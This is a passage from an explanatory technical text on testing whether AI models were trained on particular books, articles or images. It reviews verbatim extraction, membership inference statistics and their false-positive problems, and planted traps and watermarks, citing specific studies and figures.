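The 12.3 percent figure might matter to a court that takes the functional approach, but the 68.5 percent figure is more relevant to whether Meta trained on the book. The larger figure depends on how well the newer book works as a control, and even a new novel can contain old text. The control for *The Hunger Games*, for instance, was a later book in the series that repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". The researchers removed the quotations, which would have raised the threshold and caused them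 to miss some memorized text. For a long-dead author like Arthur Conan Doyle, investigators have to use looser controls, such as recent mysteries by other writers.

### When nothing comes out

The probability test is far more sensitive than waiting for a passage to appear, but it can still miss a book that the developer used. Cooper and colleagues applied it to four books from Books3, which was part of Llama's training data. It detected *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 percent of *We Were Eight Years in Power*. In the fourth, *Killer Instinct*, only one 50-token stretch exceeded the threshold.

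Failure to extract a text from a commercial chatbot is even weaker evidence that the model wasn't trained on it, because a safeguard or the wrong settings can hide memorized text. Ahmed and colleagues couldn't reliably extract *The Great Gatsby* from OpenAI's model through the developer interface, but they extracted the first four chapters in an early trial on the ChatGPT website.

*The Duchess War* is in Books3, like the other books in the study, so any developer that trained on the whole collection trained on it. None of the four models could continue its opening, but models fail this test on most of the books they train on, so its author can't tell from the result whether any of the companies used it. Trying more prompts wouldn't help much if the model never memorized a long passage. She would need a test that can detect much weaker signs of training than a page recited verbatim.

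## Membership inference and its false positives

Membership inference is a statistical test used to determine whether a given item was in a model's training data. It relies on weak signs, such as the model assigning a text a slightly higher probability than it would if it hadn't been trained on that text. Researchers call an item from the training data a member and any other item a non-member.

### Shadow models

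In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues developed membership inference for classifiers, which sort records into categories. For example, a classifier might take a shopper's purchases and return a probability for each of several shopping styles. A classifier's predictions are often more confident for the records it trained on, commonly because it fits them too closely.

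A model can classify some records confidently without having trained on them, so high confidence alone is weak evidence of membership. Shokri and colleagues built shadow models, which imitate the target and train on similar data. They knew which records each shadow model had trained on, so they could train a second classifier to recognize the probabilities a model gives its own training records. They then gave this classifier the target's probabilities for the disputed record. The attack didn't need the target's weights, only its probabilities and data resembling its training set, which they could also synthesize by querying the target.

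For models trained on 10,000 retail records, a membership inference attack had a median accuracy of 94 percent on Google's commercial service and 74 percent on Amazon's. Guessing would be right half the time. The main concern was privacy. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who can show that a patient's record was in the data also learns the diagnosis.

Membership inference is much harder on large language models because developers usually train them on most of their data about once, and a single document is a tiny part of the total.

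### Four ways to score a text

The simplest score is the average loss:

L(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | all earlier tokens)

The test reports a text as a member of the training data if the model's loss on it is below some threshold. It needs only the probabilities the target model gives the text's tokens, but it can mistake predictable text for text the model was trained on. For example, a standard rental contract has a low loss in almost any model, so the test can report it as a member even if it wasn't in the training data.

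A reference model can correct for this. The score is then the difference between two losses:

R(x) = L(x) in the target − L(x) in the reference model

Suppose the rental contract has a loss of 2.0 in both models, while a diary has a loss of 3.1 in the target and 3.4 in the reference. Judged by average loss alone, the contract looks more likely to be training data. But R is 0 for the contract and −0.3 for the diary, which correctly suggests that the target has information about the diary that the reference lacks. The investigator needs token probabilities from both models, and the reference should have been trained on similar data without the disputed text. Such a model is hard to find because developers collect many of the same web pages.

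Min-K% probability uses only the tokens that surprise the target most:

Min-K%(x) = average of −log p(xₜ) over the k percent least probable tokens

The score is based on the idea that a text the model wasn't trained on usually contains a few words that the model gives very low probabilities, and that training on the text would have raised them. Computing the score requires the target model's probability for every token, but no second model.

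The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, returns to shadow models. The investigator trains many models with the text and many without it, records the text's loss in each, and fits a normal curve to each group. If ℓ is the loss in the target, the score is

Λ(x) = p(ℓ, if trained with x) / p(ℓ, if trained without x)

Suppose the average loss on the text is 2.95 in models trained with it and 3.00 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 2.90, the likelihood ratio is about 4.5. Investigators want this ratio, but estimating it requires training dozens of models like the target, which no outsider can do for a commercial language model.

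### Close to guessing

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested these scores on the Pythia language models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile. The non-members came from the Pile's official test set, which the models never trained on, so members and non-members shared the same sources and dates.

Success is usually measured by the AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. For the largest model and the Pile as a whole, the average loss had an AUC of 0.513, Min-K% 0.521, and the reference score 0.558. AUCs were clearly higher only on GitHub code, where they reached 0.69 for that model. Duan and colleagues attribute this to a filter that had removed test files resembling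 the training data, which left unusual files as the non-members.

Non-members are also rarely entirely new. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia non-members also appeared in the Pile's training data, as did 77 percent of those in GitHub code. When Duan and colleagues kept only the Wikipedia non-members with at most 20 percent overlap, the AUC of the average loss rose from 0.516 to 0.666 for the same model, so the score had partly been measuring how much a text resembled the training data.

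Earlier papers had reported AUCs above 0.7 for language models, often with non-members written after the model's training ended. Duan and colleagues imitated this by replacing their Wikipedia non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards:

| Score | AUC, same period | AUC, later articles | True false positive rate at a supposed 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.516 | 0.680 | 9.8% |
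| Reference model | 0.579 | 0.796 | 7.5% |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 | 10.3% |
| Loss divided by compressed size | 0.524 | 0.607 | 7.9% |

The last column is the most worrying for anyone facing an accusation. If an investigator set the threshold to flag 1 percent of the later articles, it would flag 7.5 to 10.3 percent of the older articles that the model had never trained on.

### Classifiers that never query the model

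Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, asked how well one could do with no model at all. They took eight datasets that researchers had used to evaluate membership tests and tried to separate the members from the non-members using only the texts or captions. Their "blind" classifiers beat the best published result on all eight. These five show how different the clues were:

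| Dataset | Best membership test | Blind classifier | Clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia event pages | 43.2% | 94.7% | Vocabulary, including dates |
| arXiv papers, all against one later month | 5.9% | 10.6% | Years in the citations |
| arXiv papers, adjacent months | 2.5% | 2.7% | Single words |
| Image captions from LAION | 2.5% | 8.9% | Unusual characters |
| Project Gutenberg books | 18.8% | 55.1% | Format of the preface |

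The percentages are the share of members detected at a false positive rate of 1 percent, or 5 percent for the Wikipedia pages.

Researchers had tried hard to avoid such clues in some of these datasets. The Gutenberg test used only books first published between 1850 and 1910, but the non-members were added to the site later, after it had changed the links in its prefaces from ".htm" to ".html". A program had translated the LAION non-members' captions into English, so they lacked the occasional Russian letters found in the members' captions.

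Das and colleagues conclude that results on these datasets show nothing about what the models leaked. That follows, but it doesn't show that the membership tests detect nothing. Most of the blind classifiers were trained on labelled examples of members and non-members, which the membership tests generally don't have, and on three of the eight datasets the blind classifiers beat the tests by less than a point. To find out what the tests can detect, researchers need members and non-members that differ only by chance.

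### The best results so far

Two recent experiments meet that condition. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters, each on a random half of a pool of web texts. They ran LiRA with 128 shadow models per attack, far more than any outsider could train to attack a commercial model. When the models trained once on the usual amount of data for their size, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Ten passes over the same data raised the AUC to 0.797 for a smaller model.

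LiRA's most confident predictions were also unreliable. Of the 1,000 texts it rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 287 were not in it. Half of the texts in the pool were members, so a member was only about 2.5 times as likely as a non-member to rank in the top 1,000.

None of the 713 true members among them was easy to extract. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts to extract with a 90 percent chance of success. Membership inference can therefore detect texts that extraction misses, but with far less certainty.

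The other experiment used OLMo 2 1B, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and the order in which it was used. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert. They then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining, replacing some of the original data with the chosen documents. The institute's own model was trained on everything else in the same order but not on the inserted documents, so it served as a control.

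For the 4,832 pairs of new documents inserted once, training made each token of a document about 2 percent more probable on average, relative to its partner. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4 percent of pairs, so the trace is real. But documents varied so much that few could be identified individually:

| Test | AUC | Members detected at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
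| Best scores without a reference model | 0.566 | At most 1.6% |
| Reference model retrained on the same data in another order | 0.745 | 3.7% |
| The twin as reference | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| The twin, with scores adjusted for noise in each document | 0.778 | 8.8% |

An outsider never has the twin, and could train the second-best reference only if the developer had published its training recipe and data. The closest available reference for OLMo is the version published just before the final training stage, which gave an AUC of 0.603.

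Detection improved when Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind of document. With the twin as reference, they caught 52 percent of posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange but only 5.5 percent of arXiv papers. Repetition made arXiv papers easier to detect. They caught about 6 percent of those inserted once, 41 percent of those inserted four times and 79 percent of those inserted eight times, though these figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each of the higher counts. All these results come from one small model near the end of its pretraining. Documents inserted early in the final stage kept at most 21 percent of their initial effect, so texts from the first months of a long training run may be even harder to detect.

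### Five true hits and 99 false ones

Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 documents, 100 of which the developer used for training. The test identifies 5 percent of those 100 at a false positive rate of 1 percent, which is within the range Banaei and colleagues achieved with the twin.

true hits = 100 × 0.05 = 5
false hits = 9,900 × 0.01 = 99

The publisher gets 104 positive results, and about 95 percent of them are wrong. If the developer had used half of the documents, the same test would give 250 true positives and 50 false ones, so about 83 percent would be right. The publisher can't tell which case applies without knowing how many documents the developer used, which is what it wanted to find out.

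A stricter threshold reduces false positives but misses more members. In the experiment with the twin, the adjusted score detected 2.94 percent of members at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. At those rates, the publisher would get about three true positives and ten false ones, and would miss the other 97 members. More than three-quarters of the publisher's accusations would still be wrong.

### GPT-4o and the paywalled books

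The best-known audit of a closed model does not use token probabilities. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) tested whether OpenAI's models recognized 34 books from O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher that had no licensing agreement with OpenAI. O'Reilly Media is co-author Tim O'Reilly's company, so the team had unusual access to the texts and an interest in the result.

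They used a quiz from *DE-COP* (2024), which works on any chatbot. The model sees a real paragraph and three paraphrases of it, written in this case by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and must pick the original. Because chatbots sometimes favour a particular position in a list, the team repeated each question with the four passages in all 24 possible orders. A book's score is the share of correct answers, averaged over its paragraphs.

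A capable model might recognize human writing without having been trained on the book. The team therefore compared books published before GPT-4o's training cutoff of October 2023 with books published after it, excluding those from 2023. If GPT-4o were only recognizing human writing, it should do equally well on both groups.

The model did better on the older books. On paragraphs behind the paywall, the AUROC for telling older books from newer ones was 0.82. The 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 0.60 to 0.96, because the comparison involved only 24 books. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an earlier model with its own cutoff, scored 0.54.

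The two groups differ in date, which is the weakness Das and colleagues criticized. Rosenblat and colleagues offer two defences. First, the quiz compares each paragraph only with paraphrases of itself, which contain the same names, dates and concepts, so a blind classifier that looks for dates would have no advantage. Second, any difference in language between the older and newer books should also have helped GPT-4o Mini, a smaller model with the same cutoff, but that model scored only 0.56.

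The first defence is good but incomplete. The books are technical, and GPT-4o's training data would cover older software through manuals and forums. The model might therefore reject a paraphrase that garbled a command, which it couldn't do for software released after its cutoff. Some authors may also have used chatbots to help write the newer books, which would make the originals harder to tell from a chatbot's paraphrases. Either effect would raise the AUROC even if OpenAI had never used the books.

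GPT-4o Mini is a weak control for such effects because it may be less sensitive to them. Rosenblat and colleagues acknowledge that its lower score could reflect its size, and that a smaller model may also memorize less. A better control would be a model as capable as GPT-4o, with a similar training cutoff, whose developer could show that it was not trained on the books.

They also found that two of the supposedly unseen books were contaminated. Familiar text among the newer books would narrow the gap between the groups and make the AUROC too low, so the contamination probably matters less than it seems to.

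The most striking claim was that OpenAI might have used paywalled text. GPT-4o recognized the paywalled paragraphs better than the free previews (AUROC 0.64 for the previews), but the gap was not statistically significant when the paragraphs were matched more closely. Rosenblat and colleagues now treat that comparison as secondary. Every book they tested was also in LibGen, a large pirate library, so OpenAI could have had the full text without getting past O'Reilly's paywall.

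The study is some evidence that GPT-4o trained on at least some of these books. It can't show how often a model that had never seen them would reach 0.82, and it doesn't support conclusions about any single book.

### A test for images

In 2025, Matyas Bohacek and Hany Farid, who was Getty's expert in the London case, published a black-box test for image generators. The investigator gives the generator a picture to start from and a caption, then measures how closely the generated pictures resemble the original. The resemblance tends to be closer if the model was trained on the original. Bohacek and Farid evaluated the test on pairs of pictures with similar content, only one of which was in the training data.

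Pairing removes the most obvious differences in subject, so it is clearly better than comparing old pictures with new ones. It may leave differences in camera, compression or editing, so testers should also check whether a blind classifier can separate the pairs. To test a commercial generator, a photographer would need comparable pictures that the developer can't have had, most naturally her own unpublished work.

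### The world nobody can sample from

Zhang and colleagues, who devised the Harry Potter thought experiment, argue that no membership test on ordinary data can be a training data proof, meaning evidence that convinces a third party with a known chance of error. The error that matters is the chance of accusing a developer who didn't use the item x:

true false positive rate = P(test flags x, over models trained without x)

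Outsiders can retrain a tokenizer to measure this, but not GPT-4o, so they use control texts instead:

usual estimate = share of control texts that the test flags in the one existing model

The usual estimate of a membership inference test's false positive rate can be very different from the true rate. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text that would get a low loss in half of all training runs that exclude it, while every control text always gets a high loss. The usual estimate is then zero, but the true false positive rate is 50 percent.

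The OLMo experiment suggests that such bad luck is a minor problem in practice. When Banaei and colleagues compared two models trained on the same data in different orders, the probability per token of an unseen document typically differed by less than 1 percent, compared with a 2 percent effect from training on it. Related data had a much larger effect. ArXiv papers that the model never saw became about 4 percent more probable per token, apparently because it had trained on other arXiv papers. Training on a paper itself added about another 2 percent. Someone who compared the model with its twin, without using unseen arXiv papers as controls, could easily mistake the effect of related papers for the effect of training on the paper itself.

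This experiment also shows that it is sometimes possible to compare models trained with and without particular documents. Banaei and colleagues could do so because the institute had published its data, its training recipe and a finished model to compare against. A commercial developer could make the same comparison for its own model, at least for a late stage of training, but an outsider can't.

The argument shows that the false positive rate is unknown, not that it is high. An audit like the O'Reilly study can still change how likely it is that a model was trained on a text, and a journalist or regulator may reasonably question the developer because of it. But it can't support a statement such as "there is only a 1 percent chance that an innocent model would give this result". To support a statement like that, Zhang and colleagues recommend extraction or random marks planted before publication.

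### Collections, drafts and better controls

Defenders of membership inference have three main replies. The most successful is dataset inference, which tests a whole collection at once so that many weak signals add up. If d is the average difference within pairs divided by its standard deviation, a test at the 5 percent level has an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect with about

n = 6.2 / d²

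pairs. With the twin as reference, d was 0.71, so 13 pairs were enough. A retrained reference needed 14 pairs, and the published earlier version of the model needed 87. Many publishers have far more than 87 documents.

They rarely have matching documents that were kept out of training. Each of those 13 documents had one, taken from the same source and excluded by a coin flip. Averaging removes random noise, but not a difference that all the documents share. Suppose a developer trained on many arXiv papers but none from a certain university. If the university compared its papers with unseen Wikipedia pages, the papers would probably show a larger gain. Testing 10,000 papers instead of 100 would make this false result look more certain.

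According to Zhang and colleagues, Maini and colleagues proposed using an author's unpublished drafts as the missing comparison texts. A newspaper, for example, could compare each published article with its earlier drafts. If a model consistently assigns higher probability to the published versions, the newspaper has evidence that the developer trained the model on them.

The drafts match the published articles in topic and date, which solves much of the problem. But an editor chooses the final version because it is better, and a model may favor polished prose whether or not it was trained on it. This bias would disappear if the newspaper prepared two equally good versions and published one at random. Few publishers would do that with whole articles, but adding a random string achieves much the same thing. Other sites also quote and imitate the published version and never the drafts, so a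 model may have learned the wording from them. This problem is severe for Harry Potter and probably slight for a local council report that nobody quoted.

The third reply is to correct the controls statistically. Researchers can take members from just before the cutoff and non-members from just after it, or discard texts until a classifier can no longer tell the groups apart. Das and colleagues also recommend comparing any membership test with a strong blind classifier. This check is easy to run, and every audit should include it.

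Correction reduces the error but can't guarantee a false positive rate, because it removes only the differences that someone thought to look for. Even with arXiv papers from adjacent months, Das and colleagues found words that distinguished the groups slightly better than chance. Narrow windows also limit what an investigator can test. If a model's cutoff is in February but the developer last collected arXiv papers the previous summer, none of the February papers are members, and the test misses the thousands of older papers that the developer did use. A stated cutoff can also be too early. OpenAI has said that some of its training data might be newer than the official date.

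### Near-copies and denials

Membership tests also fail on texts that almost match the training data. Duan and colleagues took passages that Pythia had trained on, replaced a single token with a random one, and applied the reference score. A threshold that flagged 10 percent of genuine non-members flagged less than 1 percent of these near-copies. A random token makes a passage less probable, but the same threshold also flagged only 1.7 percent of arXiv passages and 0.7 percent of Wikipedia passages that GPT-4 had paraphrased.

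Whether these are errors depends on the claim. The paraphrase was not in the training data, so "non-member" is literally correct. But *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a lightly modified text may still contain the original's sensitive information. An author who tests a manuscript when the developer trained on the edited book could likewise get a negative result, so every version the developer might have had is worth testing.

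A developer can also try to refute a positive result. In 2023, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri showed that the owner of a small image classifier can construct a plausible training record that omits the disputed item. The owner replaces each batch of data that contained the item with another that would have changed the weights in almost the same way. The altered record leads to nearly the same model, so a court that relied on it could wrongly clear the developer. Kong and colleagues tested the method only on small models, and it may be impractical for a large language model.

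An honest developer can defend itself by running the accuser's test on one of its earlier models that finished training before the disputed text existed. If the test flags that model too, that result is a false positive.

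## Marks planted in data before it is published

Mapmakers and dictionary editors planted marks to catch copyists long before language models existed. If a mapmaker draws a street that doesn't exist, or an editor invents a word, a competitor who prints it too can't plausibly claim to have found it independently. The *New Oxford American Dictionary*, for example, included the made-up word "esquivalience".

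The website Genius hid a mark in its song lyrics by mixing straight and curly apostrophes. With the straight ones as dots and the curly ones as dashes, they spelled "red handed" in Morse code. In 2019, Genius announced that it had found the pattern in lyrics in Google's search results. The message takes 22 apostrophes, which can form about 4.2 million patterns, so a chance match was very unlikely. Google replied that it licensed lyrics from other companies, and the pattern couldn't show which company had copied them. Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms of use. It lost because the courts held that copyright law ruled out its contract claim.

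Anyone can see such a mark in a copied page, but a language model trained on the page may never output the mark. The owner therefore usually has to look for a small change in the probabilities the model gives to text, which requires knowing how large a change could arise by chance.

### Drawing the mark by lot

Suppose a newspaper generates 1,000 random strings, draws one by lot, prints it in an article and locks the other 999 away. When a new model comes out, the newspaper computes the model's loss on every string and sorts the strings from lowest loss to highest. If the model never trained on the printed string, nothing distinguishes that string from the others, so it is equally likely to take any place from 1 to 1,000. With N strings, the chance that it lands in the first k places is

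p = k / N

Ranking first therefore gives a p-value of 0.001, and ranking 30th gives 0.03. The p-value can't go below 1/N, but alternatives are very easy to generate. A random nine-digit number has a billion possible values, and the newspaper can compare the printed number with a random sample of the rest.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this test's false positive rate is at most k/N. For any given model, at most k strings can rank in the first k places, so a randomly drawn string is one of them with probability at most k/N. The proof assumes nothing about how the developer built the model. Unlike in ordinary membership inference, the false positive rate depends only on the newspaper's random draw, so nobody has to retrain the model without the text to estimate it. The bound holds even if the model happens to give strings with many sevens a low loss, because it includes the chance that the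 newspaper drew one of those strings.

The draw must be random, and publishing the mark must not influence other text that the model might train on. An old map trap shows how the second condition can fail. In the 1930s an American company put an invented town called Agloe on its map of New York State. A shop owner there apparently took the name from the map, so when Agloe appeared on a rival's map, the rival could point out that the Agloe General Store stood there. Zhang and colleagues recommend a meaningless string hidden in a page's code, which few people will read or discuss. Another site may still copy the whole page, including the string, so a positive result doesn't show that the developer took the page from the newspaper.

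An owner can combine results from several documents by drawing a separate mark for each. Suppose the newspaper marks 20 articles, each with a string drawn from its own set of 1,000. For a model that trained on none of them, about two of the 20 printed strings should rank in the top 100 of their sets. If eight do, the p-value is about 0.0004, even if none of them ranks first. The newspaper has to count all 20 articles, including those with poor results.

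### How many copies a model needs

The p-value limits false accusations, but it doesn't ensure that the test will detect a model that did train on the mark. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, measured this in a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. They generated nonsense passages, or traps, and inserted one into each of thousands of public-domain books, between 1 and 1,000 times per book. The model then trained on each book twice. The best score, which compared the model's loss with that of a reference model, gave these AUCs:

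| Copies in the book | 25-token trap | 50-token trap | 100-token trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.510 | 0.550 |
| 10 | 0.515 | 0.506 | 0.552 |
| 100 | 0.524 | 0.521 | 0.639 |
| 1,000 | 0.557 | 0.627 | 0.748 |

Only the longest and most often repeated traps were reasonably detectable. A thousand copies of a 100-token trap take up 100,000 tokens, about the length of the average book in the experiment. Less predictable traps were easier to detect, with an AUC of around 0.8, compared with 0.65 for the most predictable.

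Even 0.748 is weak evidence about a single book. At that value, a published trap would rank above about three-quarters of the unpublished ones, so its typical rank would be around 250 out of 1,000, with a p-value of 0.25. A publisher could get much stronger evidence by combining books. If the traps in ten books had an average rank of 250, the p-value would be about 0.0025.

Spreading copies of a mark over many documents seems to work far better than repeating them in one. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, added one random string to every document in a collection. In small models trained on 100 million tokens, longer strings were easier to detect, and marking more than about 200 documents added little. More training data made the strings harder to detect, but larger models memorized them better. When the researchers increased model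 size and training data together, 256 marked documents were still enough to detect the string.

Wei and colleagues also used a natural experiment in BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters and mostly public training data. Programmers often post hashes, which are long codes that look random, on the question-and-answer network StackExchange. The researchers compared BLOOM's loss on these hashes with its loss on random codes of the same length, and could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least 90 times in the training data. Some of the longest hashes, with 128 characters, differed from the random codes by more than ten standard deviations, including one that occurred only 12 times. Two other long hashes occurred often but were hard to detect, and both were repeated many times within one document.

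BLOOM is about 135 times larger than the model with the traps and was trained on far less text, which probably explains much of the difference. But repeating a trap within a document may also be an inefficient way to plant a mark. With 1,000 copies of the trap in a book of average length, each stretch of text the model processed at once would have contained about ten copies. The model could predict most of them by copying an earlier one, without storing the trap in its weights.

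*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study published in October, supports this explanation. The researchers fine-tuned models to rewrite rough emails, and some of the answers had to include a four-digit code. When the code was visible in the rough email during training, the model learned to copy it and could not recall it once it was hidden, even after many repetitions in training. When the code was hidden during training too, the model could learn to recall it reliably from the sender's name and the rest of the email. The study covers only fine-tuning in which the model learns to predict the answer but not the prompt, so the effect may be weaker in pretraining.

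Planted codes that appeared twice in training were detectable when the data also included codes that appeared up to 64 times, but not when every code appeared twice. Codes that appeared late in training were easier to detect than earlier ones. An owner cannot control these conditions in a commercial model, so a negative result is weak evidence that the developer did not use the marked pages.

### Marks in ordinary prose

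A random string at the bottom of a page is easy to delete, and it would look out of place in a benchmark question. Wei and colleagues also tried replacing letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". Readers can't see the difference, but a tokenizer can split the altered words into unusual pieces. The marks become weaker if many owners use this method, because the model is then trained on most of the possible spellings anyway. They can also damage a benchmark. *STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) reports that Llama 3 8B's score on TriviaQA fell from 68.9 to 44.3 when the questions were marked this way.

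STAMP uses a language model to rewrite each question several times. The owner publishes one version, chosen at random, and keeps the others private, then tests whether the published versions are more predictable to a suspect model than the private ones. This avoids the main problem with comparing an article to its unpublished drafts, because every version comes from the same process and the published one is picked at random.

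Each version also has a statistical watermark. A secret key and the preceding tokens determine which part of the vocabulary is "green" at each step, and the rewriting model slightly favours green tokens. Rastogi and colleagues continued training a model with a billion parameters on 6.7 billion tokens that included four marked benchmarks, with each question appearing once. The p-values ranged from 0.0007 to 0.0000066 with the watermarks, and from 0.02 to 0.0014 without them.

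These p-values are probably too small. The test treats every question as independent evidence, but the researchers appear to have used one published key for a whole benchmark. If a clean model happens to assign high probability to the words this key favours, it will assign higher probability to the published version of many questions at once. A strict rank test of one published key against five private ones could not give a p-value below 1/6. The researchers' own checks on clean models found no false positives, but *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) reports that STAMP's false positive rate across random keys can exceed its stated level. Drawing a new key for every question, which the method allows, should solve most of the problem.

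A model trained on watermarked text can start to favour green tokens itself. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Llama model on 100,000 exercises written by another model. Using the fine-tuned model's weights, they detected the trace with a p-value below 0.00001 even when only 5 percent of the text was watermarked.

According to Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Google and Anthropic now watermark text from Gemini and Claude, and OpenAI offers a watermark to developers who use its models. Each company could test a rival's model for its own watermark. Finding it could provide evidence of distillation, though the rival might have picked up the watermarked text from the web.

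For benchmarks, researchers can compare the strength of the trace with how much the model gained from the leak. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens. Four passes over a watermarked set of easy science questions raised accuracy by 4.3 points and gave a p-value of 0.001. Eight passes raised accuracy by 9.5 points and gave a p-value of about 0.000003. On a smaller benchmark, four passes raised accuracy by 3.1 points, but the p-value was 0.06. The paper wrongly describes the p-value as an upper bound on the probability that the model is uncontaminated. That probability also depends on the prior odds.

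These tests all need token probabilities or the model's next-token predictions, which many commercial interfaces don't provide. Huang and colleagues designed a mark that an owner can detect from generated text alone. They drew 250 pairs of common words at random and had GPT-5 edit a benchmark so that the words in each pair appeared together more often. Then they asked the suspect model for 20,000 quiz questions and counted how many of the chosen pairs appeared together unusually often. If 5 percent of all possible pairs appeared together that often, about 12 or 13 of the chosen 250 should do so in the output of a model that hadn't trained on the edited benchmark. A count of 25 would have a p-value of about 0.001.

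In 60 tests on fine-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, this method detected the mark 58 times at the 5 percent level. TRACE, an earlier method that also needs only generated text, detected its own mark 36 times. The models had trained on the marked questions three times, at the end of their training, so the method may detect the mark much less often if a crawler picked up the benchmark only once during pretraining.

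### Invisible marks in images

Stability's filters removed many pictures with visible watermarks, but they would probably miss a mark too faint to see. Ditria and Drummond (2023), in *Hey That's Mine! Imperceptible Watermarks are Preserved in Diffusion Generated Outputs*, trained one network to produce 128 faint patterns and another to recognize them. They added one pattern to every picture in one category of a small dataset, such as airplanes, and trained a diffusion model on the whole set. Then they generated 12,800 pictures and checked whether that pattern appeared unusually often in the generated airplanes.

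At medium strength, where people could hardly see the pattern, the p-value was far below one in a million, even when the marked category made up 1 percent of the dataset. At the faintest setting, the test still worked when the category made up 10 percent of the data but failed at 1 percent, with a p-value of 0.194. Cropping, rotating and blurring the pictures before training did not remove the pattern, provided the recognition network had trained on such changes.

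One percent is a large share of a commercial dataset. Getty's 12.3 million pictures were only about 0.6 percent of the list that Stability drew on, and an individual photographer's share would be thousands of times smaller. Marking a narrow subject may help, since the owner can then generate pictures of only that subject. The p-values also come from a standard test that assumes a clean model would produce every pattern equally often in each category. An owner who chose one of the 128 patterns at random could avoid that assumption by using the rank test, but the lowest possible p-value would then be 1/128, or about 0.008.

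### How developers can remove a mark

Developers routinely delete duplicates from their training data. Most compare whole documents, so a trap string planted in 200 different articles would survive. Some also delete repeated passages, which would remove most copies of the string. Meeus and colleagues argue that deleting repeated passages takes a lot of computation for large datasets and can make the model worse at some tasks. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes avoiding this deletion by planting slightly different versions of the string instead of exact copies. This could work, since Liu and colleagues got models to reproduce texts after training them only on damaged copies.

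Filters for strange text could also remove the marks, though Meeus and colleagues found that common filters did not catch their traps. They also hid a trap in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that a widely used crawler collected it. A developer who knew about the method could easily discard hidden text, or convert lookalike letters back to ordinary ones. Synonyms are harder to undo. *LexiMark* (2025) replaces the least predictable words in a sentence with even rarer synonyms. To get a valid p-value from such a mark, the owner would have to choose at random between synonyms that fit equally well.

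Paraphrasing the data before training would remove most of these marks. *SIGIL* (Weinberg, June 2026) describes five kinds of mark: rare words, invented phrases, unusual word order, distinctive claims, and identifiers in code comments. The paper reports an AUC of 0.864 even when a developer paraphrases everything, but Weinberg did not train any language models. All 36,000 trials were simulations in which a formula set how much each mark would raise the model's probabilities. The AUC and the paper's headline likelihood ratio of 73.4 therefore reflect the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence that marks survive paraphrasing.

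The idea behind the result is still plausible, because a paraphrase usually keeps a claim even when it changes the wording. But the owner would have to publish a false or dubious claim, and readers might believe it and repeat it elsewhere. A clean model could then learn the claim from those readers, as with Agloe.

### Proving that the draw was honest

A third party can rely on the p-value only if the owner drew the mark before publishing it. A dishonest owner could search old articles for a phrase that the model knows well, invent 999 alternatives that it doesn't know, and announce a rank of 1. Weinberg suggests storing the marks in sealed escrow. A simpler option is to publish a hash of the full list, the chosen mark and the scoring method on the day of publication. Nobody can read the list from the hash, but anyone can later check that the owner hasn't changed it. The scoring method should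 be included because an owner who tries 20 methods and reports the best one has a false positive rate much higher than the reported p-value.

A record of where the mark appeared also matters. If the owner posted the same string on a public forum, a positive result wouldn't show that the developer used the newspaper's articles. Using a different mark on each site, or one on subscriber pages and another on free pages, could help identify the source.

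Even an honestly drawn mark can, by chance, have a high false positive rate, and this matters when an owner tests many models with the same mark. Dao and colleagues describe the same problem in watermarks for AI-generated text. Suppose 90 percent of keys never flag human writing and the other 10 percent flag a tenth of it. The average false positive rate is 1 percent, but a company that drew a bad key would have a rate of 10 percent for as long as it used that key. In their tests of SynthID, Google's watermark, on Python code, the worst of 1,000 keys wrongly flagged more than 40 percent of samples when the false positive rate was supposed to be 1 percent.

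A planted string that one model finds unusually predictable without having trained on it may be predictable to other such models too. If so, positive results from five models are not five independent pieces of evidence. The owner can check for this by running the test on models that finished training before the mark was published. Dao and colleagues propose a stricter threshold. To keep the overall risk at 1 percent, one can allow a 0.5 percent chance of drawing a bad key and a 0.5 percent false positive rate for the rest, then multiply the two. For planted marks, that gives a threshold of 0.000025, so the owner would need at least 40,000 alternatives.

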